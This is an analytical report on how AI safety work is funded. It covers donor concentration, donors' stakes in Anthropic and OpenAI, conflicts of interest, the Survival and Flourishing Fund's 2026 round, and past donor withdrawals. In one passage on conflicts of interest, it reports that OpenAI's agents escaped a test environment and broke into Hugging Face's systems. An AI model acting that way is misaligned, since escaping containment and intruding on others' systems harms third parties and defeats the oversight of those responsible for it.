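Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher and a critic of the field, has mapped the same money. According to Fortune (2025), she documented hundreds of groups that promote strictly regulating or halting advanced AI, and traced much of their funding to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Her total at that time was more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

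Weiss-Blatt's main finding, that a few donors supply most of the money, agrees with Manifund's. Her total is less useful as a measure of campaigning. It covers efforts to study existential risk from AI as well as efforts to reduce it, so a grant for research on how language models work internally can count alongside a grant for lobbying. The total is also a poor guide to who was funding the field in 2025, because it includes Bankman-Fried, whose fund closed in 2022.

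### Dependence in single organisations

Few grantees publish enough to calculate an index of their own, but Epoch AI does. Its *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more since 2022, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving accounts for $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed, or 96%. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for 2.5%, and the rest comes from a few individuals and one other organisation. Although the list names nine funders, the index for these gifts is 0.91, which is equivalent to having about 1.1 equal-sized funders.

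Without the gifts of October 2026, Coefficient Giving's share is still 93%, so the latest renewal is only part of the reason the share is so high. Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million that month, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, three-year renewal it has announced, so this looks like a first instalment. If the other two instalments follow and nothing else changes, the share will rise again.

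Epoch AI also earns money from contracts with companies and public bodies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU AI Office, but does not publish the amounts. It states that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so contracts must supply less than half. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is therefore between about 48% and 96%. A fall in contract income would hurt Epoch, but probably less than losing Coefficient Giving's funding.

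Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Coefficient Giving as its "sole funder to start", so Resolution's index is 1. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once its research has shown results. New organisations often have to start with one funder, and the size of this grant at least gives Resolution time to look for others.

Coefficient Giving has been Redwood Research's main supporter for years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it helped Redwood get started and still funds it. The latest grant is for more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's total income can't be determined from this figure, but $35 million a year is as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all of its grantees in 2025. No other donor with a record in the field could easily take over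 a grant of that size.

BlueDot Impact has a broader funding base. According to Manifund, it has raised $71 million in total, of which $25.6 million (36%) came from a single three-year grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. Coefficient Giving's total share is higher, because it made another grant in September 2026 when it transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot.

A list of donors reveals little about concentration without the amounts they gave. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank), and a fund supported by an association of AI companies. If each gave a fifth, FAR.AI's index would be 0.2. If one gave 80% and the others 5% each,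 it would be 0.65. The second pattern seems closer to the truth, because $30 million would be hard to reach from such sources without at least one very large grant. Schmidt Sciences spread about $10 million over 27 projects in 2025, and the companies' fund began with only a little over $10 million for all its grantees.

Some grantees have looked for other donors but not found enough. Muehlhauser discusses why good organisations still have funding gaps, and notes that some want more varied support but that money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer. This shortage may ease if the newer funders in Manifund's table give what they have promised.

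### Companies and governments

Manifund's totals leave out most company and government money. The largest commitment Manifund mentions separately is from the chip maker Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, and the data-labelling company Mercor has committed $5 million. Two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work.

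These sums change the measured concentration only slightly. Nvidia's promise is worth $50 million a year, in computer time rather than cash. The British fund includes contributions from Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which are already in Manifund's table. Adding a generous $100 million for 2026, split between two new sources, would still leave Coefficient Giving with 51% of the total and the concentration index at 0.30. TNW also cites $350 million from Anthropic, of which $200 million is for work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place fellows in non-profits. That money belongs in the total only where the recipients do AI safety work.

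Including AI companies' spending on their own safety researchers would change the result far more, but companies rarely publish those figures. If four companies each spent $250 million a year, for example, adding them to the 2026 figures would cut Coefficient Giving's share to 35% and the index to 0.17, about what six equal funders would produce.

This spending belongs in the total if we want to know who decides what safety research gets done, and by that measure the patrons have much less power than they appear to have in Manifund's table. But it is of little use to a non-profit that loses its main grant, because the non-profit cannot apply for a share of a company's payroll. METR would refuse company money even if it were offered. The philanthropic index is therefore the better guide for organisations outside the companies.

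These figures all treat the funders as independent. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz, like those of the newer donors who work at AI companies, depend heavily on the AI industry. If r is the correlation between donors' departures and H is the index, the effective number of donors is 1 / (H + (1 − H)r). With r at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the effective number is 1.2 for 2025 and 1.4 for 2026, so most of the gain from 2026's new funders would disappear.

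## Ownership records: donors' stakes in AI companies

Ownership records only partly support Chen's suspicion that the fortunes of the field's main donors depend on the AI industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but public records do not show how much of the company either still owns. More is known about a new group of potential donors, whose wealth is largely in Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

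### What the existing patrons own

Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about Moskovitz's investment. Moskovitz helped get Anthropic started and was a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The article says only that the stake would now be worth "billions", and the couple's spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Social media posts attribute a stake of over $7 billion to Good Ventures, but the article does not support that figure. The posts may confuse Good Ventures with Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm whose Anthropic stake is put at that amount in John's *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (2026).

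After the transfer, the couple no longer gain personally when those shares rise, but the non-profit does, and it may fund AI safety work. An American private foundation has to list its shareholdings in its tax return, but a public charity can report its investments as a total, so outsiders may never learn which shares it holds.

The rest of the fortune probably also has some exposure to AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes Coefficient Giving's money as coming overwhelmingly from the couple's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer. Any Meta shares Moskovitz has kept would probably lose value if AI shares fell, though less than Anthropic's would, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

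Tallinn's stake is even harder to estimate. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the company's earliest investors but gives no amount. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first funding round, which raised $124 million, identified him as the lead investor. It also named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which Manifund lists as a former name of Macroscopic. Four of the funders in Manifund's table are therefore linked to that round. Any of these investors may have sold shares since then.

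Anthropic's share-sale filing is of limited use for tracing donors' stakes. A company going public in the United States has to name its directors, its top executives, anyone selling shares in the offering, and holders of more than 5%. At the offering price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $70 billion, so an early investor could own tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares without appearing in the filing.

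### The new fortunes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. The table uses the later price for the Anthropic promises and OpenAI's 2025 valuation for the OpenAI Foundation's figure.

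| Source of money | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not binding; recipients undecided |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $49 billion | Follows the employees' pledges |
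| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Holds its shares; no timetable for grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | Holds its shares; plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 |

The co-founders' pledge is the least certain of these. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the seven co-founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell or give away most of their shares. Each did sell about $280 million of shares in the offering, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The pledge's value also changes quickly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price in October. Less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's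 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes reports that TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged about $23 billion at $95 a share. Many of the gifts go into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying the money out, so a charity may wait years for it after the employee has given up the shares.

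The Public Benefit Fund already holds a 5% stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic owns the fund outright. The board may contribute another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explains that because the fund is a limited liability company, it has no legal minimum payout and files no public tax return. However, Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities.

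The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. According to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), it can also appoint the company's board. Unlike the Anthropic co-founders, the foundation has no personal fortune to fall back on if it gives its shares away, but it also has no personal use for the money.

The payments Canelakes lists are far smaller than these totals. Anthropic has pledged $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Both sums came from the company rather than from the co-founders' pledge, and a spokesperson said the San Francisco gift did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

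It is also unclear how much of the new money will go to AI safety. Anthropic gives the labour market as an example of what its fund might work on, and says its safety research will mostly stay inside the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has justified the co-founders' pledge mainly as a response to extreme inequality. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, at least one co-founder will soon give to a government savings programme for children.

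### Berger's projection

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has now done so.

TNW traces the number to an essay from May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion, and assumed that they would pay out 10% a year:

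$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year

The estimate therefore also depends on the shares keeping their value, the co-founders honouring pledges they are free to withdraw, and everyone giving fairly quickly. If donors paid out 5% a year instead of 10%, the annual figure would be $18.5 billion. Ransohoff also describes a case in which valuations double and donors pay out faster, making the annual figure approach $100 billion. That would take a payout of about 13.5% a year.

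Donors may give more slowly than forecast. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than their predecessors. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending so much money well is hard. Coefficient Giving would probably advise some of the new donors, so Berger is not a disinterested forecaster. But he also pointed out that $40 billion is less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

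Even a small part of the $37 billion would transform AI safety, since 5% of it equals the $1.85 billion Manifund expects as the total for the whole field in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field over the next several years. These are only hopes, the sum includes investments as well as grants, and the post is a recruitment notice. Still, Coefficient Giving's staff talk to many of these donors and are better placed than most people to know their plans.

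### If AI shares fall

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations: if the shares fell, the budget for scrutiny would shrink with them. The following example estimates what an 80% fall would do to the $1,852 million that Manifund expects for 2026. It assumes that every donor cuts its giving in proportion to its loss of wealth, and it has to guess how much of each donor's wealth is in AI shares:

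- The OpenAI Foundation has all its wealth in AI shares, so its AI safety grants fall by 80%, from $250 million to $50 million.
- Coefficient Giving's donors have half their wealth in AI shares, so their grants fall by 40%, from $1,000 million to $600 million.
- The donors behind Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons also have half their wealth in AI shares. Their grants fall from $309 million to $185 million.
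- The other funders own no AI shares and still give $293 million.

The total drops to $1,128 million, a loss of 39%. If only Coefficient Giving's donors had owned AI shares, the loss would have been 22%. A high value of r in the donor-loss formula represents a common cause of this kind.

Coefficient Giving's exposure matters most and is the hardest to estimate because of the undisclosed stakes. The field would lose 22% of its income if Coefficient Giving's donors had 10% of their wealth in AI shares, and 56% if they had 90%.

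If Anthropic's shareholders were giving the field an extra $2 billion a year and held all their wealth in AI shares, the crash would cut the field's income by 60%, from $3,852 million to $1,528 million. The new donors would make the field's income more volatile, but after the crash it would still be $400 million higher than without them. The harm would come from organisations hiring staff and signing leases as if the larger income were permanent.

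Assuming that grants would fall in proportion to wealth is probably too pessimistic for some donors. After an 80% fall, the OpenAI Foundation would still have $26 billion, and $250 million is about 1% of that. A donor who gives away 5% of a fortune each year and then loses 40% of it could keep grants steady, at least for a while, by giving away 8.3% of what remains. Grants already paid should be safe. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the argument that, unlike grants from FTX, gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be clawed back.

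Donors with much of their wealth in one company may be slow to diversify. Lock-up rules prevent many Anthropic shareholders from selling for now, and some may not want to. Transformer found that would-be buyers had struggled to find employees willing to sell, because many staff thought the company was worth more than its valuation.

Shares in AI companies do not always move together. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose by roughly 6% after the chip maker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. But one day is weak evidence, and a fall as large as 80% would more likely have a cause that affected the whole industry.

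A fall in AI companies' share prices could reduce donations when safety work needed them most, depending on why the shares fell. After a serious accident, shares could collapse just as governments wanted more research on how to prevent another one. A price war could also bring shares down by wiping out the companies' profits, even as their models kept getting more capable. But if shares fell because progress had stalled, there would be less urgent work to fund. If AI instead advances faster than investors expect, donors who own the shares will have more to give as the danger grows. Someone worried about rapid progress therefore has a reason to keep some AI shares, but also a reason not to make a charity's payroll depend on them.

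### Critics whose funders own the shares

A researcher who criticises an AI company while funded by its shares would have a conflict of interest, even if AI shares never fell. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new Claude model is dangerous, regulators delay its release, and Anthropic's shares fall. The fund that pays for the evaluator's next grant then loses value. The evaluator may still report the danger, but readers have to trust that it is independent.

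Conflicts of interest can also make safety researchers too harsh on a company. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in analysts from Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals. If the non-profit that received their stake still holds it, an organisation close to Redwood's funders could gain from a report that damaged OpenAI. There is no evidence that this affected the investigation, and Redwood produced the findings jointly with METR, which has different funders and refuses money from AI companies.

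The older patrons' public positions mostly conflict with their financial interests. Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". Grants are stronger evidence than statements, and Tallinn's also conflict with his interests. According to Manifund, his priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which would probably make AI companies less valuable. A stricter test would examine the patrons' positions on rules that burden some companies more than others, because an investor in Anthropic could gain from a law that slowed its rivals, even if the law also burdened Anthropic.

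The newer donors are closer to the companies. Most Anthropic employees who give will still work at the company, which adds to their gifts. Sataua explains that the co-founders can give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help to control 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Even very generous giving would therefore not separate them from the company. A group that publishes a damning report on OpenAI and then applies to the OpenAI Foundation is asking for money from the body that appoints OpenAI's board.

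Some organisations avoid the problem by refusing such money. Astralis Foundation, for example, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. But Manifund's summary of the rule does not mention outside investors, who may own more of a company than most of its employees do.

The risk of a crash and the conflict of interest need different remedies. A cash reserve would protect a research group from a crash, but its donor would still have the same interest in the company's success. A donor who sold all AI shares and bought government bonds would address both problems, though some loyalty to former colleagues might remain. Moving shares into a donor-advised fund without selling them addresses neither, because the money available for grants still rises and falls with the company.

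### Giving the equity to a malaria charity

Coefficient Giving now invests in some companies as well as making grants. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would donate their entire stake in any for-profit AI or biosecurity company they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving's reason was that its funding of AI policy should be independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect.

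According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027. The Against Malaria Foundation describes a grant under the arrangement in August 2026 as the largest it has ever received from Coefficient Giving, though its value will depend on how the companies perform.

The policy removes a direct conflict of interest. Without it, Coefficient Giving could invest in a company that sells safety tests and pay a think tank that campaigns for compulsory testing, and Good Ventures could profit if testing became law. Under the policy, the profit goes to a charity that has no part in choosing AI grants.

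As Manifund describes it, the policy applies to companies that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in. It does not specify what happens to the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna had already transferred to an unnamed non-profit, or to shares they own personally. It does not cover Tallinn, Anthropic's employees or the other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. The words "by default" leave room for exceptions. Because these investments are small compared with the donors' fortunes, the policy does little to protect grantees from a general fall in AI shares.

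A weaker financial interest may remain even in the companies it does cover. Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of global health and has allocated $1 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends. If the Against Malaria Foundation's AI shares became very valuable, Coefficient Giving could give less to malaria and more to its other causes. How much this matters depends on whether it would cut its malaria grants in response.

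## Grant decisions and testimony: effects on priorities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much Tallinn and Moskovitz each gave to every recipient in its 2026 main round, so we can compare what the two donors funded from the same applications. The table sorts the 115 grants, worth $63.1 million, by the recipient's main activity.

| Main activity | Example | Total ($ million) | Share of Tallinn's money | Share of Moskovitz's money |
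|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research and engineering | Atlas Computing | 21.2 | 35% | 31% |
| Policy and law | Centre for the Governance of AI | 13.1 | 21% | 20% |
| Training, events and community | Lightcone Infrastructure | 8.7 | 13% | 15% |
| Evaluation and forecasting | METR | 7.8 | 14% | 11% |
| Public advocacy and media | PauseAI | 2.6 | 6% | 2% |
| Other causes, or unclear | SecureBio | 9.8 | 11% | 21% |

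The sorting is rough because many groups do more than one kind of work. For example, Palisade Research tests whether AI systems will misbehave and also publicises the results. The table lists it under evaluation, and moving it would raise public advocacy and media from 4% of the round to 7%.

Tallinn and Moskovitz paid for a similar mix of work. Tallinn gave a larger share to advocacy and media, while Moskovitz gave more to other causes such as biosecurity and research on ageing. But the same twelve evaluators advised both men, so the similarity is weak evidence that the two donors think alike.

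Tallinn and Moskovitz often backed different groups within each type. Tallinn was the only donor for 45 of the 115 grants, and those 45 received 44% of his money. Moskovitz was never the only donor, but 22% of his money went to grants to which Tallinn contributed less than $50,000.

### Two sets of priorities

Coefficient Giving's categories of visibility, safeguards and capacity are broad enough to cover most work in the field. Tallinn's published priorities are much more specific, and someone could accept all of Coefficient Giving's categories but oppose some of his proposals, such as speed limits. According to Manifund's summary, he wants to restrict AI through certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants to support controls built into the hardware and good uses of AI, for instance in healthcare.

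Some of Tallinn's funding closely matches his list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes a separate 2024 round that distributed $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a form of hardware-level control. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that start inspecting one another's security before releasing new models.

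The main round follows the list more loosely. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its donors' priorities "play a guiding role", but evaluators may support work outside them. Tallinn's three largest contributions in 2026 went to Oath Technologies ($2.7 million), METR ($2.2 million) and Atlas Computing ($2.0 million), none of which is a campaign group. He has still funded mostly AI work. In 2025, when he was the only named donor, about $29 million of the fund's $34.3 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

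PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its global organisation received $1.02 million from Tallinn, as one would expect from his list. It also received $480,000 from Moskovitz, who is evidently willing to fund some confrontational groups, although the grant was less than 2% of his money in the round.

Several of Coefficient Giving's grantees, including Redwood Research, Resolution, MATS and BlueDot Impact, received nothing from Tallinn in the round. Moskovitz gave nothing through Coefficient Giving to METR, the AI Futures Project (which forecasts the course of AI development) or the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These gaps could reflect disagreement, but a group may simply not have applied, or the donor may have thought the group already had enough money. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a post by one of the round's evaluators,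 explains that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the groups it fully funds.

### Research or advocacy

In the 2026 round, policy and law groups received five times as much money as public advocacy and media groups. In a series of EA Forum posts in 2025, a critic who had run an advocacy group in Washington argued that this kind of balance is wrong. The critic estimated that three people research American AI governance for each person doing advocacy, and argued that the field already has a dozen good policy ideas but almost nobody to turn them into bills and persuade legislators to pass them.

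The critic partly blamed the people who choose the grants. By the critic's count, grantmaking teams have about four academic-style thinkers for each political advocate. The academic-style thinkers may find research proposals easier to judge, and they may be friendly with the researchers who send them. The critic also complained that the major funders have no written scoring system that would expose such a bias.

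The count depends on one person's judgement of other people's careers, and someone with a doctorate and two years in a senator's office could go in either group. The critic put short, lightly anonymised descriptions of the staff in a separate document. For a related census of experience outside effective altruism, the critic relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies at five funders: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Profiles are reasonable evidence of where people have worked, but poor evidence of what they think of lobbying.

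If the count is right, 80% of grantmakers are academic types (a ratio of four to one), and 75% of the people working on American AI governance are researchers (three to one). The grantmakers are therefore hardly more academic than the field they come from, and the figures would look much the same if funders hired from the field without favouring anyone. Earlier grants may have made the field this academic, but a count made at one moment isn't enough to tell.

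The five funders saw the last post in the series a week before it appeared. Several people sent corrections. The critic called these helpful but thought they did not change the main point, that funders judge most AI governance proposals informally. That point is more convincing than the head count. The critic had previously helped run competitions for homelessness grants, where a project could earn, for example, up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, and everyone could see the final scores. But, as the critic accepts, nobody can yet measure whether a policy paper or a meeting with a senator has made an AI catastrophe less likely. A written scoring system would show the grantmakers' preferences but would not make them correct, and if the same staff wrote it, it might well give most of the points to research.

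### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The fund asks its evaluators, called recommenders, to estimate how much good each applicant would do with different amounts of money. Software turns these estimates into proposed grants. The evaluators then compete to persuade the donors, who decide only at the end how much money to allocate to each evaluator's choices.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round had a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The fund created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024, with separate evaluators who concentrate on those two values (*Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information*, 2026). Every eligible application goes to all three tracks. The fund planned to give the Main Track, with six evaluators, the largest budget.

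| Track | Expected ($ million) | Actual ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | – | 10.40 |
| Total | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The last of the four sources of recommendations seems, from its name, to be an average of the human evaluators' judgements. The total was more than twice the top of the expected range, partly because Moskovitz joined as a second donor, but Tallinn's $34.1 million alone would have exceeded the top of that range. The fund often gives more than it forecasts. For example, it estimated $10 million for the first half of 2023 and distributed $21 million.

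The split between the tracks is harder to explain. The Freedom Track received almost eight times the top of its range, so three evaluators directed about half of the round's money. They could recommend any eligible applicant, so that money did not necessarily go to projects about freedom.

Some applicants received nothing despite evaluators' recommendations. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, can decline to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Ethan Ashkie, its chief executive, acknowledged in September that the handling of the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, and that the company had not carried through some recommended applications. According to Manifund, the company does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame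 public debate about AI. Manifund does not say how many applications were refused or who submitted them.

The rules may have affected peaceful advocacy too. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes new and confusing eligibility policies, some of them meant to exclude a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. Ashkie replied to the post and corrected several points about software and workload, but not this one. In 2025 three American advocacy groups, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, received $2.9 million from Tallinn through the fund, or 8.5% of that year's total. None is on the 2026 list. They may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere. But if the new policies kept them out, the company that runs the process was working against its main donor's published priorities, because speed limits and liability laws need campaigners.

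The company consulted other organisations about proposals whose merits were in dispute. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that nine organisations agreed to review 30 to 35 proposals and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It now says that the panel's opinions are not binding and calls the earlier description a miscommunication, for which Ashkie takes responsibility.

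Four members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI also received grants in their own names in the same round, worth $2.4 million between them. The company invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, so this overlap was likely. An established grantee may be well placed to judge whether a protest group would do harm, but the two may also be competing for the same money. The company shows each member's individual opinions to its own staff and to the donors, but not to the evaluators. A member that depends on those donors therefore has some reason to give opinions they will like.

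The fund announced its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew the one for John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment and had received $258,000 through the fund in 2025. The fund objected to his public statements, not his research, calling them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that any of about 40 people can approve, but the donors would not pay the rest. This is direct evidence that grantees can lose money over what they say in public, though not that the donors punish criticism of themselves. Many employers and universities would also cut ties with someone over sufficiently offensive remarks. Other grantees may still become more careful, especially if they are unsure which statements the fund would object to.

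### Testimony about criticism

The best-known complaint that funding discourages criticism comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that a narrow set of utopian and utilitarian assumptions dominated the study of existential risk, and that the field should become more diverse and democratic. In an account published alongside it, they wrote that some colleagues, often senior ones, had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These colleagues thought criticising leading effective altruists could make it harder to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

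Cremer and Kemp added that they did not know whether the fear was justified. Their evidence comes from people who read drafts of one paper, not from a sample of the field, and it concerns existential risk in general as well as AI. Some readers thought the paper lacked rigour, so part of the opposition may have had nothing to do with money. Others read the drafts carefully and helped improve them. The account is good evidence that some senior researchers expected funders to punish criticism. However, this paper was published, and the account cannot be used to estimate how many others went unpublished.

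Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues published a 2024 study of the field's epistemic culture, meaning how its members decide what counts as knowledge. They argued that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Of the activities they describe, prize competitions are the clearest case of money affecting ideas, because the donor sets the question and pays for the answers it prefers. But the study did not include a survey of what grantees had decided not to write, so it cannot show how common self-censorship is.

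A second evaluator in the 2026 round wrote, in a comment on *SFF is very suboptimal*, that the fund had suggested waiting until September, when it would have a final policy, before writing about the evaluator's greatest concern. The evaluator agreed. Asking someone to wait is milder than asking them to keep quiet, and the fund asked an adviser rather than a grantee, but the delay lasted for most of the period in which public criticism could have changed the round.

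There is also evidence that critics can do well. The first evaluator published a harsh post while the donors were still deciding on the grants, and another reader could not recall seeing anyone in that position do so before. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had publicly criticised Good Ventures for withdrawing from several areas in 2024. In 2026 Moskovitz gave Lightcone $3.0 million, his largest gift in the round. However, Habryka is unusually prominent, and a junior researcher with one possible funder might not expect the same treatment.

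### Did the same arguments persuade everyone?

Donors and researchers may agree because the same arguments convinced them both. This is probably true of the field's central belief, that advanced AI could be catastrophic. MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, ten years before Coefficient Giving entered the field, so its researchers can't have adopted the worry to please Moskovitz. People from MIRI also advise donors. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both help lead MIRI, among its six Main Track evaluators.

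Shared arguments are a weaker explanation for which projects get the money. In the 2026 round, all three tracks considered the same applications, and the evaluators could read one another's notes. If the merits of the applications had determined the grants, it would have made little difference whose recommendations the donors followed. Under the original plan, the Freedom Track would have directed about 14% of the money, but the donors raised its share to 49%. They may have done so because its evaluators argued better than the others, but a different pair of donors could have listened to the same people and divided the money differently.

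The refused applications are a more direct test, because Survival and Flourishing Corp turned them down even though evaluators wanted to fund them. Emerson thought this kind of open conflict made power visible. Here the power belonged to an intermediary, and there is no public evidence that Tallinn or Moskovitz asked for the refusals.

The 2024 hardware round could provide another test. Tallinn wanted controls built into AI hardware, and the fund invited proposals. The applicants' earlier papers and grant applications would show whether most of them were already working on such controls before the announcement. If they were, the donor helped an existing line of research to grow. If most began afterwards, the money probably changed what they worked on.

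## Withdrawals: Musk, FTX and Good Ventures

When a donor leaves, its grantees have to replace the money or manage without it, so departures show how much grantees depend on a donor more directly than grant decisions do. AI safety has had three well-known departures: Elon Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Good Ventures left several areas of work in June 2024.

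These withdrawals would be good natural experiments if the donors had left for reasons unconnected with the organisations they funded. FTX comes closest, because its grantees had nothing to do with the fraud that brought it down. Musk left OpenAI during a dispute about control and money, and that dispute could have changed OpenAI even if he had stayed. Good Ventures chose which areas to leave, so the groups it dropped differed from those it kept.

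### Musk and OpenAI

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its backers had committed $1 billion. Musk had suggested this figure in emails that OpenAI published in 2024. He thought $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's budget, and he offered to cover whatever the other backers did not provide.

OpenAI says the non-profit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, or roughly 14% of the pledge in total. Reports of the 2026 trial differ slightly on Musk's share. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. But according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, his last contribution came four years before he sued in 2024, which puts it in 2020. Musk kept paying the office rent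 after his cash gifts stopped, which may explain the differences.

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that advanced AI would need computing power costing billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise in donations. They and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected in an email that this could give one person absolute control over the technology. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others left or firmly committed to keeping it a non-profit. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

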